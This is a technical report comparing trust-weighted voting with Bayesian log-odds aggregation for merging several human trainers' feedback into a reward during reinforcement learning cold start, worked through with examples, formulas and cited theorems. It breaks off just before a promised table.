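# Trust-weighted voting and Bayesian aggregation of human reward signals during cold start

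## Turning several people's feedback into one reward

Trust-weighted voting and Bayesian aggregation are two rules for combining the judgements of several fallible people into a single reward for a learning agent. Both use an estimate of how often each person is right. Trust-weighted voting adds up the estimates for the people on each side of a question and picks the side with the larger sum. Bayesian aggregation treats the estimates as probabilities and multiplies them, which makes the best possible use of them if they are accurate and people err independently. Nobody has accurate estimates at the start of training, and in 2022 three researchers at the University of Southampton claimed that voting is steadier during this period.

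### Learning from human reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to collect as much total reward as it can. In many tasks the reward is sparse: an agent crossing a grid may receive nothing until it reaches the goal or steps off a cliff, and then it must still work out which earlier moves mattered.

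Interactive reinforcement learning fills the gap with feedback from a trainer, a person who watches the agent and judges its actions "good" or "bad". In *MTIRL*, the work behind the Southampton claim, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) ask the trainer only whether the action was the best one available. A yes gives a positive reward and a no gives a negative one, so a decent action that wasn't the best counts as bad. They chose yes-or-no answers because these demand little of the trainer and mistakes in them are easier to correct than mistakes in a score.

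The human answer can replace the environment's reward or supplement it. Guo and colleagues replace it. Guo's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth*, continues that work and reviews both options. Human reward on its own can produce good results quickly, but people give too few answers to cover every situation, so performance tends to suffer in the long run. Adding human reward to the environment's lets the agent keep learning after the people have left, but someone must decide how many points a "good" is worth, and Guo finds no accepted way to do this. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, avoid that problem by leaving the reward unchanged. They treat each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best and change the policy directly.

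*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how language models learn from people in three steps. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to score well on those predictions. The standard version assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. Liu and colleagues object that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this biases the reward. Differences in values are a special case because two annotators who want different things may both be right, but trust-weighted voting and Bayesian aggregation, in the form compared here, assume that each question has one right answer and that a trainer's answer either matches it or doesn't.

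### Why several trainers, and why merge them

Guo and colleagues note that an agent with a single imperfect trainer cannot get past a critical state if the trainer gives the wrong answer there. Perfect trainers are hard to find. Guo and colleagues give the examples of investment, where nobody foresees the market, and medicine, where several doctors are a safer guide than one. Yamagata and colleagues add that accurate feedback is expensive, and that a mixed pool of experts and non-experts can supply more feedback, though the answers will be infrequent and will contradict each other.

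Combining feedback from several trainers makes the reward more accurate as long as they make mistakes independently. If each trainer is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistake from the same manual, their agreement on that point is no stronger evidence than one vote.

The agent's learning algorithm, however, takes one reward per action, so if three trainers say an action was good and two say it was bad, their answers have to be combined. If the five answers are fed in one after another, the agent in effect averages them, counting every trainer equally. This works poorly when some trainers are much more reliable than others. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers whose share of right answers ran from 20% to 90%. An agent that used 80% for all of them collected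 clearly less reward than one that estimated each trainer's reliability as it learned.

### One vote under three rules

A trainer's *accuracy* is the true probability that the trainer's judgement is right, which in practice nobody knows. *Trust* is the system's current estimate of that accuracy, a number between 0 and 1. *Decision accuracy* is the share of questions on which the combined answer is right.

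Suppose an agent in a maze turns left. Ana says "good", but Ben and Cleo say "bad". The system assigns a trust of 0.9 to Ana and 0.6 to each of the others.

- Under **simple majority vote** every trainer counts equally. The result is "bad", by two votes to one.
- Under **trust-weighted voting** each vote counts in proportion to trust. Ana brings 0.9 to "good"; Ben and Cleo together bring 1.2 to "bad". The result is still "bad".
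- **Bayesian aggregation** starts from a different question: how probable is this exact pattern of votes if "good" is the right answer, and how probable if "bad" is? In the first case Ana is right and the other two are both wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. In the second Ana is wrong and both others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If neither answer was likelier beforehand, "good" comes out four times as probable as "bad", an 80% chance.

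The names in this literature are confusing. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, work through the same three trust values and also arrive at the answer of the trainer with 0.9, but they call their rule weighted majority voting. That name is accurate, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weighted votes. But the weights are logarithms of odds, not the trust values themselves, so in this report their rule counts as Bayesian aggregation. "Trust-weighted voting" here always means adding up the plain trust values.

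Which answer to believe depends on whether the trust values are correct. With these three trainers, Bayesian aggregation always returns Ana's answer, and both kinds of voting always return the majority's. If trust matches accuracy, Bayesian aggregation is right 90% of the time and voting 79%. If the system has misjudged everybody and all three trainers have an accuracy of 0.7, Bayesian aggregation still follows Ana and is right 70% of the time, while voting is right 78% of the time.

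### Cold start

Cold start is the early period when a system has too little evidence to tell good trainers from bad ones. The term covers three separate shortages, which need different solutions.

A question may get few answers because trainers are busy or skip what they do not know. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, each of fifty trainers answers a given question with a probability of 10%, so a question gets five answers on average, but about one in nine gets two or fewer. This shortage can last throughout training, however well the system estimates each trainer's reliability, and only asking more people relieves it.

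**Few past answers per trainer.** A new trainer has no record, so the system assigns a *base rate*, the trust a trainer receives before there is any evidence about them. (Guo and colleagues give 0.5 as the value for random answering.) The first few answers add little evidence. A trainer with an accuracy of 0.7 has a more than one in five chance of getting at most one of the first three questions right, and so of appearing less accurate than random guessing. Over 300 questions, a record below one half is practically impossible. In a fixed group of trainers, the shortage ends as answers accumulate, but it recurs with every new trainer.

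*Ground truth*, the right answer against which a judgement could be checked, sometimes arrives late, as when a borrower defaults years after the loan, and sometimes never arrives. Until it does, no one can say how many of a trainer's answers were right, even if there are thousands of them. Trainers are usually scored against the system's own combined answers instead, but Guo warns that a wrong decision then corrupts the trust values, which mislead later decisions. Yamagata and colleagues can partly check for this because their agent also learns from the environment's reward and can compare the trainers' opinions with its own experience. Guo and colleagues respond that a similar method will not work well when the environment's rewards are very sparse, which is the situation that called for human trainers in the first place.

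The last of these shortages, the lack of an answer key, makes the choice of rule more important. Without a key, the system judges trainers against the early combined answers, so the rule that produced those answers also affects whom the system trusts later. If there were a key, a bad rule in the first hundred questions would only produce some wrong rewards.

### What "stable" can mean

People who call one rule more stable than another may have any of three properties in mind.

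In one sense, a rule is stable if its decision accuracy varies little when the same training is repeated many times with new random trainers and errors. Guo and colleagues use the word this way. They repeat each simulation 100 times and take narrower error bars as the sign of a more stable method.

*Small change in the decision when trust is slightly wrong.* Bai and colleagues show that, with the votes fixed, changing the estimated trust in one trainer under Bayesian aggregation has no effect until the estimate crosses a threshold, where a decision flips and decision accuracy changes abruptly. In the maze example, lowering the trust in Ana from 0.9 to 0.7 changes nothing, but just below 0.7 the Bayesian answer switches from "good" to "bad". Trust-weighted voting has no such threshold in this vote, because even a trust of 1 in Ana would not outweigh the total of 1.2 on the other side.

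Researchers can judge an aggregation method by how close it comes to the performance of an imaginary system that has every trainer's true accuracy and uses it perfectly. Bai and colleagues call a small gap "stability of optimality". Because the comparison requires the true accuracies, researchers can measure the gap in a simulation or bound it in a proof, but they can hardly ever observe it with real people.

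A rule can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, a rule that ignores the trainers and always answers "bad" is unaffected by errors in trust, and its decision accuracy on a fixed list of questions is the same in every run. It is also useless, but only the gap to known accuracies reveals this. Trust-weighted voting has a mild form of the same defect in the maze example. When the trust values are true, it is insensitive to errors in Ana's trust but settles 11 percentage points below what was attainable. Steady error may well harm an agent's learning more than scattered error, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel when the agent revisits a state, whereas a mistake that recurs on every visit to a state teaches the wrong action there.

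### The claim of 2022

Guo and colleagues write that weighted voting is "more stable in the initialization phase", because Bayesian aggregation relies on trust values that are not yet reliable and is therefore vulnerable to bad feedback. Once evidence has accumulated, they expect Bayesian aggregation to be more accurate. Guo likewise writes in the thesis that weighted voting has low accuracy when the trust values are highly reliable.

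They built the *hybrid rule* on this reasoning. It blends the results of trust-weighted voting and Bayesian aggregation according to how uncertain the system is about the trainers who answered. With no evidence, it uses only voting, and the Bayesian share grows as uncertainty falls.

Either part of the claim can fail without the other. Bayesian aggregation might overtake voting so early that the initialisation phase hardly matters, or voting might steady the early answers while leading the system to trust the wrong people. The error bars offered for the claim compare the hybrid rule with Bayesian aggregation on decision accuracy over whole runs of 1,000 questions, so they do not isolate the opening phase. A narrower bar for the hybrid rule is also at best indirect evidence about voting alone.

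## How the two rules treat the same votes

Trust-weighted voting and Bayesian aggregation often pick the same answer when given the same votes and trust values. The formulas show which votes lead them to different answers, and the claim that voting is steadier is about those votes.

### The two formulas

Let G be the set of trainers who called an action "good", B the set who called it "bad", and τ (tau) the trust in a trainer. Guo writes trust-weighted voting as each side's share of the total trust:

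$$V(\text{good}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} \tau_i}{\sum_{j \in G \cup B} \tau_j} \qquad V(\text{bad}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} \tau_i}{\sum_{j \in G \cup B} \tau_j}$$

Both shares have the same denominator, so the side with the larger total trust wins. In the maze vote from the previous section, Ana (trust 0.9) said "good" while Ben and Cleo (0.6 each) said "bad". The shares are 0.43 for "good" and 0.57 for "bad".

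Bayesian aggregation starts from the probability of the votes under each possible right answer:

$$L(\text{good}) = \prod_{i \in G} \tau_i \prod_{j \in B} (1-\tau_j) \qquad L(\text{bad}) = \prod_{i \in B} \tau_i \prod_{j \in G} (1-\tau_j)$$

Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that "good" is right:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{g}\, L(\text{good})}{\pi_{g}\, L(\text{good}) + \pi_{b}\, L(\text{bad})}$$

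The two π terms, which trust-weighted voting lacks, are prior probabilities, meaning how likely each answer was before anyone voted. Guo sets both to 0.5 when there is no prior information, and the maze vote then gives "good" a probability of 0.8. But an untrained agent may well choose the best action less than half the time. If only one in four of its actions is the best, the prior odds are three to one against "good", and the same votes give it a probability of 0.57.

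The formulas above follow Guo's thesis because the 2022 paper by Guo and colleagues contains what look like printing errors. The paper's Bayesian formula multiplies over every pair of opposing trainers, so most factors are counted more than once. In the maze vote, it makes "good" 36 times as probable as "bad", when the correct ratio is four. A unanimous vote has no opposing pairs, so the printed formula would give "good" and "bad" a probability of 50% each. The paper also prints the same sum for both voting shares.

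### Bayesian aggregation is also a vote

Dividing L(good) by L(bad) leaves one factor per trainer, τ/(1−τ), which is the odds that this trainer is right. Ana's odds are 9 to 1, and Ben's and Cleo's are 1.5 to 1. The people who said "good" multiply the total and the people who said "bad" divide it, so the maze vote comes to 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4. With equal priors, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = \sum_{i \in G} \log\frac{\tau_i}{1-\tau_i} \;-\; \sum_{j \in B} \log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}$$

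"Good" wins if the right-hand side is positive. Bayesian aggregation is therefore also a weighted vote, where each trainer's weight is the log-odds of their trust value. Ana's weight is 2.20, and Ben's and Cleo's are 0.41 each. Unequal priors add a term to the sum, as if another trainer had voted, but don't change the trainers' weights.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a wider gap. One student is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent, and two others are each 51% sure that he is guilty. The log-odds weights are 1.15 for the innocent vote and 0.04 for each guilty vote, so the group should find him innocent, with 75% confidence. Adding the plain percentages gives 0.76 for innocent and 1.02 for guilty, so the group finds him guilty even though the two students who voted that way are nearly guessing.

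### Why log-odds weights are the best possible

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that log-odds weights give the highest attainable decision accuracy if the trainers' accuracies are known, their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Any set of votes is possible whichever answer is right, and a decision rule must choose one answer. Bayesian aggregation always chooses the more probable one, so no rule can do better on average.

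The table lists every case for three trainers and assumes that the trust values in the maze example are the true accuracies.

| Who is outvoted | Probability that the majority is right | Probability that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all agree) | 0.324 | 0.016 |
| Ben | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Cleo | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Ana | 0.036 | 0.144 |

The middle column adds up to 0.792, the decision accuracy of voting. The larger number from each row adds up to 0.900, the decision accuracy of Bayesian aggregation. The entire difference comes from the last row, where Ana disagrees with all the other voters. This happens on 18% of questions, and she is right on four out of five of them.

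In this trio, Bayesian aggregation is no more accurate than Ana by herself, but weak trainers can still be useful in a larger group. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, take five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, either of the best two alone 90%, and the log-odds rule 92.7%. The log-odds rule follows the best two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. Trust-weighted voting ties at 1.8 to 1.8 when the best two vote against the other three, and it is right 90.2% of the time if a coin toss breaks the tie.

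The proof depends on its assumptions, of which Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as truly restrictive, since the prior is easy to estimate from data. Shapley and Grofman give an example of what can go wrong without independence. One of three people is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. If those two are each right with probability 0.9, each person has an overall accuracy of 0.6. But when all three agree, they must all be wrong, because one of them always is. Bayesian aggregation with a trust of 0.6 would give their answer a 77% chance of being right, and trust-weighted voting would choose the same wrong answer.

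A single trust value also assumes that a trainer is equally reliable whichever answer is right. For example, a lenient trainer might say "good" to 95% of the best actions and to half of the others. A "bad" from this trainer is strong evidence, with odds of 10 to 1, while a "good" has odds of only 1.9 to 1. A single trust value of 0.725, the average of the two success rates, gives both answers odds of 2.6 to 1. Guo discusses models that keep separate probabilities for each case, but prefers a single value because the larger models need more evidence, which a system lacks during cold start.

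### When the trust in Ana is wrong

The 2022 claim is about trust values that aren't yet reliable. Suppose the system's accuracy estimates are right for Ben and Cleo but wrong for Ana, whose true accuracy is *a*. Bayesian aggregation still follows her vote, so its accuracy is also *a*. Voting gives the correct decision if at least one of the others is right when Ana is right (probability 0.84), or if both are right when she is wrong (0.36). Its accuracy is therefore 0.84*a* + 0.36(1 − *a*), or 0.36 + 0.48*a*.

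| Ana's true accuracy | Trust-weighted voting | Bayesian aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.600 |

Bayesian aggregation stops following Ana when her trust value falls to 0.692, which is also the break-even accuracy. At that value, her odds are 2.25 to 1, the same as Ben's and Cleo's combined. An error in her trust value therefore worsens the decision only if it and her accuracy fall on opposite sides of 0.692. For example, if her trust value is 0.9 and her accuracy is 0.7, the error is large, but following her is still the right decision.

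Underestimating Ana doesn't favour voting either. If her accuracy is 0.9 and the system assigns her 0.65, Bayesian aggregation sides with the majority, just as voting does, and both are right 79.2% of the time. Voting has the advantage only when the system places too much trust in a lone dissenter. When the system assigns Ana 0.9, voting does 4.8 percentage points better than Bayesian aggregation if her accuracy is really 0.6, but 10.8 points worse if it is 0.9. If those were the only two possibilities, Bayesian aggregation would be the better choice as long as the chance that her accuracy is 0.9 was above 31%. The case for voting in this example therefore depends on how often a system overrates someone this badly, which can't be derived from the formulas.

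### The half-vote that everyone gets

The two rules differ in how steeply a trainer's weight rises with trust:

| Trust | Weight in trust-weighted voting | Weight in Bayesian aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

Raising a trainer's trust from 0.6 to 0.9 increases their weight by half under trust-weighted voting and more than fivefold under Bayesian aggregation. One trainer at 0.99 outweighs eleven at 0.6 in the Bayesian sum.

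With three trainers whose trust lies between 0.5 and 1, trust-weighted voting always gives the same result as simple majority vote, so the trust estimates have no effect. Two trainers who agree have a combined trust of more than 1, and the third has less than 1. By the same argument, a majority at least twice the size of the minority always wins, whatever the number of trainers. With five trainers, a four-to-one majority always wins, but a three-to-two majority can lose if the two have more combined trust than the three.

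This explains much of voting's steadiness. Errors in trust rarely change the decision because trust itself rarely changes it.

Each voting weight is the sum of a half-vote that everyone gets and the amount by which trust exceeds 0.5. In the maze vote, the half-votes put "bad" ahead by 0.5. The remaining parts are 0.4 for Ana and 0.1 each for Ben and Cleo, which puts "good" ahead by 0.2. "Bad" therefore wins by 0.3, only because more people voted for it. Berend and Kontorovich note that trust minus one half is roughly proportional to the log-odds weight when trust is close to 0.5, and they use it as a weight for trainers with very short records. Using that weight here would make "good" win, as it does under Bayesian aggregation. The two rules therefore disagree in this example because of the half-votes, and the curve of the logarithm has little to do with it.

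Near the top of the trust scale, a small error in trust changes the Bayesian weight a great deal. At a trust of 1, the weight is infinite, and a single trainer decides every question. A system that set trust to the share of right answers would give a trust of 1 to a trainer with three right answers out of three. Guo's trust formula, with a base rate of 0.5, gives 0.8 for the same record if each answer counts as one full piece of evidence, and it never reaches 1.

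Bayesian aggregation doesn't always favour the expert. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* (Ito and Sasaki, 2023) shows that one member of a trio should decide alone only if that member's log-odds exceed the other two members' combined log-odds. Otherwise simple majority vote is optimal. For three trainers whose accuracies are all above 0.5, this condition settles whether the two rules can ever disagree. Shapley and Grofman's accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 meet it, so the best member should decide. If the weakest member's accuracy rises to 0.65, the majority should decide. A change of 0.1 in the weakest member's trust can therefore switch the optimal rule, but choosing the wrong rule lowers accuracy by only two or three percentage points. The majority is right 67% of the time in the first trio and 72% in the second, while the best member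 is right 70% of the time in both.

### Trust at or below one half

Someone with a trust of 0.5 adds nothing to a Bayesian total. If the person really is guessing, that is correct. Suppose three newcomers with a trust of 0.5 say "bad" and Ana says "good". Voting returns "bad", by 1.5 to 0.9, while Bayesian aggregation returns "good" with a probability of 0.9. But a base rate of 0.5 may only mean that the system hasn't seen the newcomers before. If their accuracy is really 0.7, their three votes have combined odds of 12.7 to 1, which beats Ana's 9 to 1, and the answer should be "bad". Voting gets this right because it gives strangers half a vote. (If every trainer starts at 0.5, Bayesian aggregation has nothing to go on at all, which affects how a system can learn trust.)

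The Bayesian weight is negative when a trainer's trust is below 0.5. A "good" from a trainer with a trust of 0.2 counts as a "bad" from a trainer with 0.8, since reversing the answers of someone who is wrong four times out of five gives the right answer four times out of five. Trust-weighted voting still adds 0.2 to the total for "good". If this trainer and one with a trust of 0.6 say "good", and a third with 0.7 says "bad", voting returns "good" by 0.8 to 0.7. Bayesian aggregation gives "good" only a 14% chance of being correct.

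Reversing votes helps when a trainer really is worse than chance, but it does harm when a good trainer has had an unlucky start. Under Guo's formula, one right answer out of three gives a trainer a trust value of 0.4, again counting each answer in full. Bayesian aggregation then reverses that trainer's votes until the record recovers, whereas trust-weighted voting only gives them less weight. Voting is therefore safer during cold start in this case too, although the problem here, unlike in the maze example, is too little trust in a trainer.

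### A vote share is not a probability

Both rules return two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Guo and colleagues call both kinds of output the "correct probability" of an answer, and Guo's thesis keeps the phrase. For voting it is a misnomer. If five trainers with the same trust split four to one, voting gives the majority's answer a share of 0.8 whatever that trust is. The probability that the majority is right depends heavily on it:

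| Trust in every trainer | Voting share | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.999 |

Trust-weighted voting divides the trust behind each answer by the total trust, so the result depends on how trust is split between the answers and not on its overall level. If a question gets only one response, that answer's share is 1, even if the trainer who gave it has a trust of 0.2. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, about 3% of questions get exactly one response.

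The share also doesn't show how many people voted. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If the jurors are independent and equally accurate, the probability that the verdict is right depends on the vote margin, the jurors' accuracy and the prior, but not on the share. The larger jury's verdict is more reliable because its margin is 14 rather than 12, even though its share is 0.507 and the smaller jury's is 1. With jurors of accuracy 0.6 and equal priors, the probability of a correct verdict is 99.7% for the larger jury and 99.2% for the smaller one.

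Bayesian probabilities are accurate only if the trust values are. If all five trainers have a trust of 0.9 but a true accuracy of 0.6, a four-to-one majority is right 77% of the time, while the Bayesian rule gives it a probability of 99.9%. The voting share of 0.8 is much closer, though only by coincidence. If the true accuracy were 0.9, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time and the share would be far too low.

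The mix-up affects the hybrid rule, which takes a weighted average of the two outputs. In the maze vote, "good" has a Bayesian probability of 0.80 and a voting share of 0.43, so the average rises above 0.5 once the Bayesian part makes up 19% of the mixture. If the trainers started from a base rate of 0.5, the evidence they need to reach trust values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 gives the Bayesian part at least 40% of the weight under Guo's formula. The hybrid rule would therefore always produce Ana's answer, and the supposed steadiness of voting would give no protection if the system had overrated her.

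### One name for two rules

Many papers, including Bai and colleagues', call the log-odds rule a form of weighted voting. Berend and Kontorovich call it "weighted majority" but add that it is the same as naive Bayes, a standard machine learning method. They also distinguish it from Littlestone and Warmuth's later algorithm of the same name, which sets its weights differently and must handle more hostile conditions. Meyen and colleagues use the name "confidence weighted majority voting", and *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* adapts their model as "individual-weighted voting". Shapley and Grofman describe their "Bayesian Optimal Decision Rule" as a weighted vote.

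Guo's literature review has the same problem. It lists AdaBoost, a method for combining many weak classifiers, as an example of weighted voting, but Berend and Kontorovich find AdaBoost's weights strikingly similar to log-odds. A theorem that "weighted majority voting" is optimal is therefore usually about Bayesian aggregation, and it can't support adding up plain trust values. The quickest way to tell the two rules apart is to check the weight of a trainer with a trust of 0.5, which is half a vote in trust-weighted voting and zero under log-odds weights.

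## What theorems say about voting with estimated trust

Log-odds weights are the best possible if every trainer's accuracy is known. During cold start, the system has only a few past answers from each trainer, and no rule is then best for every group. Two lines of work measure how much less accurate the vote is without this knowledge. Berend and Kontorovich start from the number of checked questions each trainer has answered and the number answered correctly. Bai and colleagues start from trust values that may be wrong for any one trainer but are right on average.

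### The benchmark with known accuracies

Berend and Kontorovich first work out how well Bayesian aggregation does when the accuracies are known. They add up one number per trainer to get the "committee potential":

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The probability of a wrong decision is then at most exp(−Φ/2). A trainer with an accuracy of 0.9 adds 0.88 to the potential and one with 0.6 adds only 0.04, so it takes about 22 trainers at 0.6 to add as much as one at 0.9. A trainer who guesses adds nothing. A trainer at 0.2 adds as much as one at 0.8, because Bayesian aggregation reverses the votes of trainers who are usually wrong.

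The guarantee is weak for small groups. Ana, Ben and Cleo, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, have a potential of 0.96, which guarantees an error below 62%, but their actual error is 10%. If all trainers are right 70% of the time, the formula guarantees an error of 5% only with at least 36 trainers, though 15 are enough in practice. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015), the journal version of the same work, shows that the formula is close to exact for large numbers of trainers who are barely better than chance. It also proves a lower limit on the error, which is close to exact for a single trainer who is almost always right. The potential alone is not enough to distinguish these two situations.

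### A weight for trainers with one past answer

If a trainer got k of m checked questions right, the raw estimate of their accuracy is k/m. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich give the trainer a weight of k/m − ½. After a single question this is +½ for a trainer who got it right and −½ for one who got it wrong, so the system counts the votes of the first group and reverses those of the second. The probability of a wrong decision by n trainers is at most

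$$\exp\left[-\frac{8}{n}\left(\sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)^2\right]$$

and this holds for records of any length, including one answer.

Suppose all trainers have an accuracy of 0.7 and one checked answer each. A trainer's vote, reversed if their checked answer was wrong, is right if they were right both times (probability 0.49) or wrong both times (0.09), so it is right 58% of the time. It takes about a hundred such trainers to bring the error down to 5%, though the formula guarantees this only for 235 or more. One checked question per trainer is therefore enough to reach any accuracy if there are enough people, but it takes about seven times as many people as when their accuracies are known.

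The expansion of the logarithm near ½ shows how close this weight is to the log-odds weight:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac{16}{3}\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^3 + \dots$$

The factor of 4 multiplies everybody's weight equally, so it doesn't affect the decision. If the system keeps only the first term, a trainer at 0.6 gets a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.41, and a trainer at 0.7 gets 0.80 instead of 0.85. The approximation gets worse further from ½, and a trainer at 0.99 gets 1.96 instead of 4.60.

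The best mathematical argument for linear voting under sparse data is that a few answers can't justify a trust value far from ½, and close to ½ linear and logarithmic voting give nearly the same weights. But linear voting never gives a trainer a weight above ½, however good they are, so it can't make full use of one outstanding expert.

The accuracy lost by using linear weights instead of log-odds weights seems to be small. Berend and Kontorovich searched numerically for the trainer accuracies at which linear weights do worst, assuming the system knows those accuracies. They conjecture that the linear rule never falls more than 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points, behind the optimum. Three trainers are enough to produce a gap of about that size. Suppose one is almost perfect and the other two are just above 0.75, so that under linear weights the two together narrowly outvote the first. Both are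 wrong on about one question in sixteen, and the linear rule then follows them, while the log-odds rule follows the almost perfect trainer.

### Trust without the subtraction

Trust-weighted voting, as Guo and colleagues define it, weights each vote by the trust value itself, without subtracting ½, so neither the proof for short records nor the conjecture about 1/16 applies to it. Suppose one perfect trainer votes alongside a hundred people who guess, and the system knows everyone's true accuracy. Subtracting ½ gives the guessers no weight, so the decision is always right. With plain trust, the perfect trainer has a weight of 1 and the guessers have a combined weight of 50, so the decision is right about 58% of the time.

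Adding trainers can make trust-weighted voting less accurate. If 80% of trainers have an accuracy of 0.4 and the other 20% have 0.6, the weaker trainers contribute more trust to the wrong answers than the stronger ones contribute to the right answers. As the group grows, the probability that trust-weighted voting is wrong approaches 1, even though every trust value is correct, while the linear rule with the subtraction has an error probability that approaches 0.

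*Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example that separates the effect of the half-vote from the effect of bad estimates. Five experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A judge who is right only 60% of the time estimates each expert's accuracy as how often the two of them agree. This shrinks each expert's distance from ½ to a fifth of its true size, so the best expert's estimate is 0.58 and the weakest experts' estimates are 0.52. Voting with log-odds weights based on these estimates is right 89.8% of the time, against 90% with the true accuracies. Trust-weighted voting makes the same decisions as simple majority vote here, whether it uses the estimates or the true accuracies, and is right 82% of the time. The half-votes therefore lower accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the bad estimates.

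There is also a case for giving everyone a minimum weight. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, objects that log-odds weights reverse the votes of people whose accuracy is below ½, which is hard to accept in a real election. He studies weights that stay between a positive minimum and a maximum, generally rise with accuracy, and contain random errors. When there is no reason to think that voters are better than chance, simple majority vote almost surely fails to become reliable as their number grows, but he proves that suitable weights of this kind make the vote reliable for almost any such population. Noisy, positive weights can therefore work, but the result requires an ever-growing number of voters and weights that favour accurate voters strongly enough. Plain trust doesn't always meet the second requirement, as the pool of trainers at 0.4 and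 0.6 shows.

### Log-odds weights from raw records

With longer records, the system can put k/m directly into the log-odds formula. Berend and Kontorovich prove that this rule gets arbitrarily close to the benchmark with known accuracies if the records are long enough. For fifty trainers with an accuracy of 0.7, their theorem requires roughly 47,000 checked answers from each trainer to guarantee an error of at most 13%. The rule works with far fewer in practice, so this requirement is too conservative to guide a designer.

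Bayesian aggregation gives the most influence to the trainers whose weights are estimated least precisely. The necessary record length is inversely proportional to p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so a trainer with 0.99 accuracy needs a record thirty times as long as a trainer with 0.7 accuracy. The weight depends on how rare the trainer's mistakes are, and estimating that requires a record that contains some mistakes. After twenty questions, a trainer with 0.99 accuracy still has an 82% chance of a perfect record, which gives an infinite weight.

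Berend and Kontorovich also describe an agent that checks its records before using this rule. It calculates the committee potential from the estimates, and if the result is below a threshold that depends on the record lengths, it declines to decide or falls back on the linear rule for short records. This resembles the hybrid rule of Guo and colleagues, except that the agent switches all at once and a theorem limits how often unrepresentative records can mislead it. But the test is strict. To keep that risk below 5% with five trainers, each trainer needs 10,000 checked answers and an average score of about 96%.

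### What a prior changes

The infinite weights disappear if the system starts with a prior, an assumption about how accuracies are distributed among trainers. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which works as if every trainer had already given α right answers and β wrong ones. Setting α = β = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k right answers out of m, a trainer's trust is (k + α)/(m + α + β) and their log-odds weight is log[(k + α)/(m − k + β)].

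| Record | Raw estimate | Raw log-odds weight | Trust with a uniform prior | Weight with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | none | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 of 1 | 0 | −∞ | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | +∞ | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | +∞ | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

With the prior, a trainer with one right answer out of one no longer decides every question. The prior matters less as the trainer's record grows, and hardly at all after a hundred answers.

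Berend and Kontorovich prove that these weights are optimal for records of any length if the prior describes the trainers correctly. No other rule makes fewer mistakes on average over the groups that the prior could produce. The system doesn't need a separate correction for its uncertainty about each trainer, because the trust value in the table is already the probability that the trainer's next answer is right, given the record. The theorem doesn't give the rule's error rate, which Berend and Kontorovich leave as an open problem.

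Guo's trust formula with a base rate of 0.5 gives the same trust values as the uniform prior if each answer counts as one full piece of evidence. Bayesian aggregation with these values is then, from the first answer onwards, the rule that Berend and Kontorovich prove optimal. Voting can therefore be better during cold start, as claimed in 2022, only if one of the theorem's conditions fails: the prior is wrong for these trainers, their errors depend on each other, or the records contain answers that nobody checked properly.

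The prior can easily be wrong. A uniform prior assumes that half of all trainers are worse than chance, which few designers would expect of people they have recruited. The next table shows how this assumption affects voting among three trainers with one checked answer each. Both rules use the trust values from the uniform prior, and a coin toss breaks ties.

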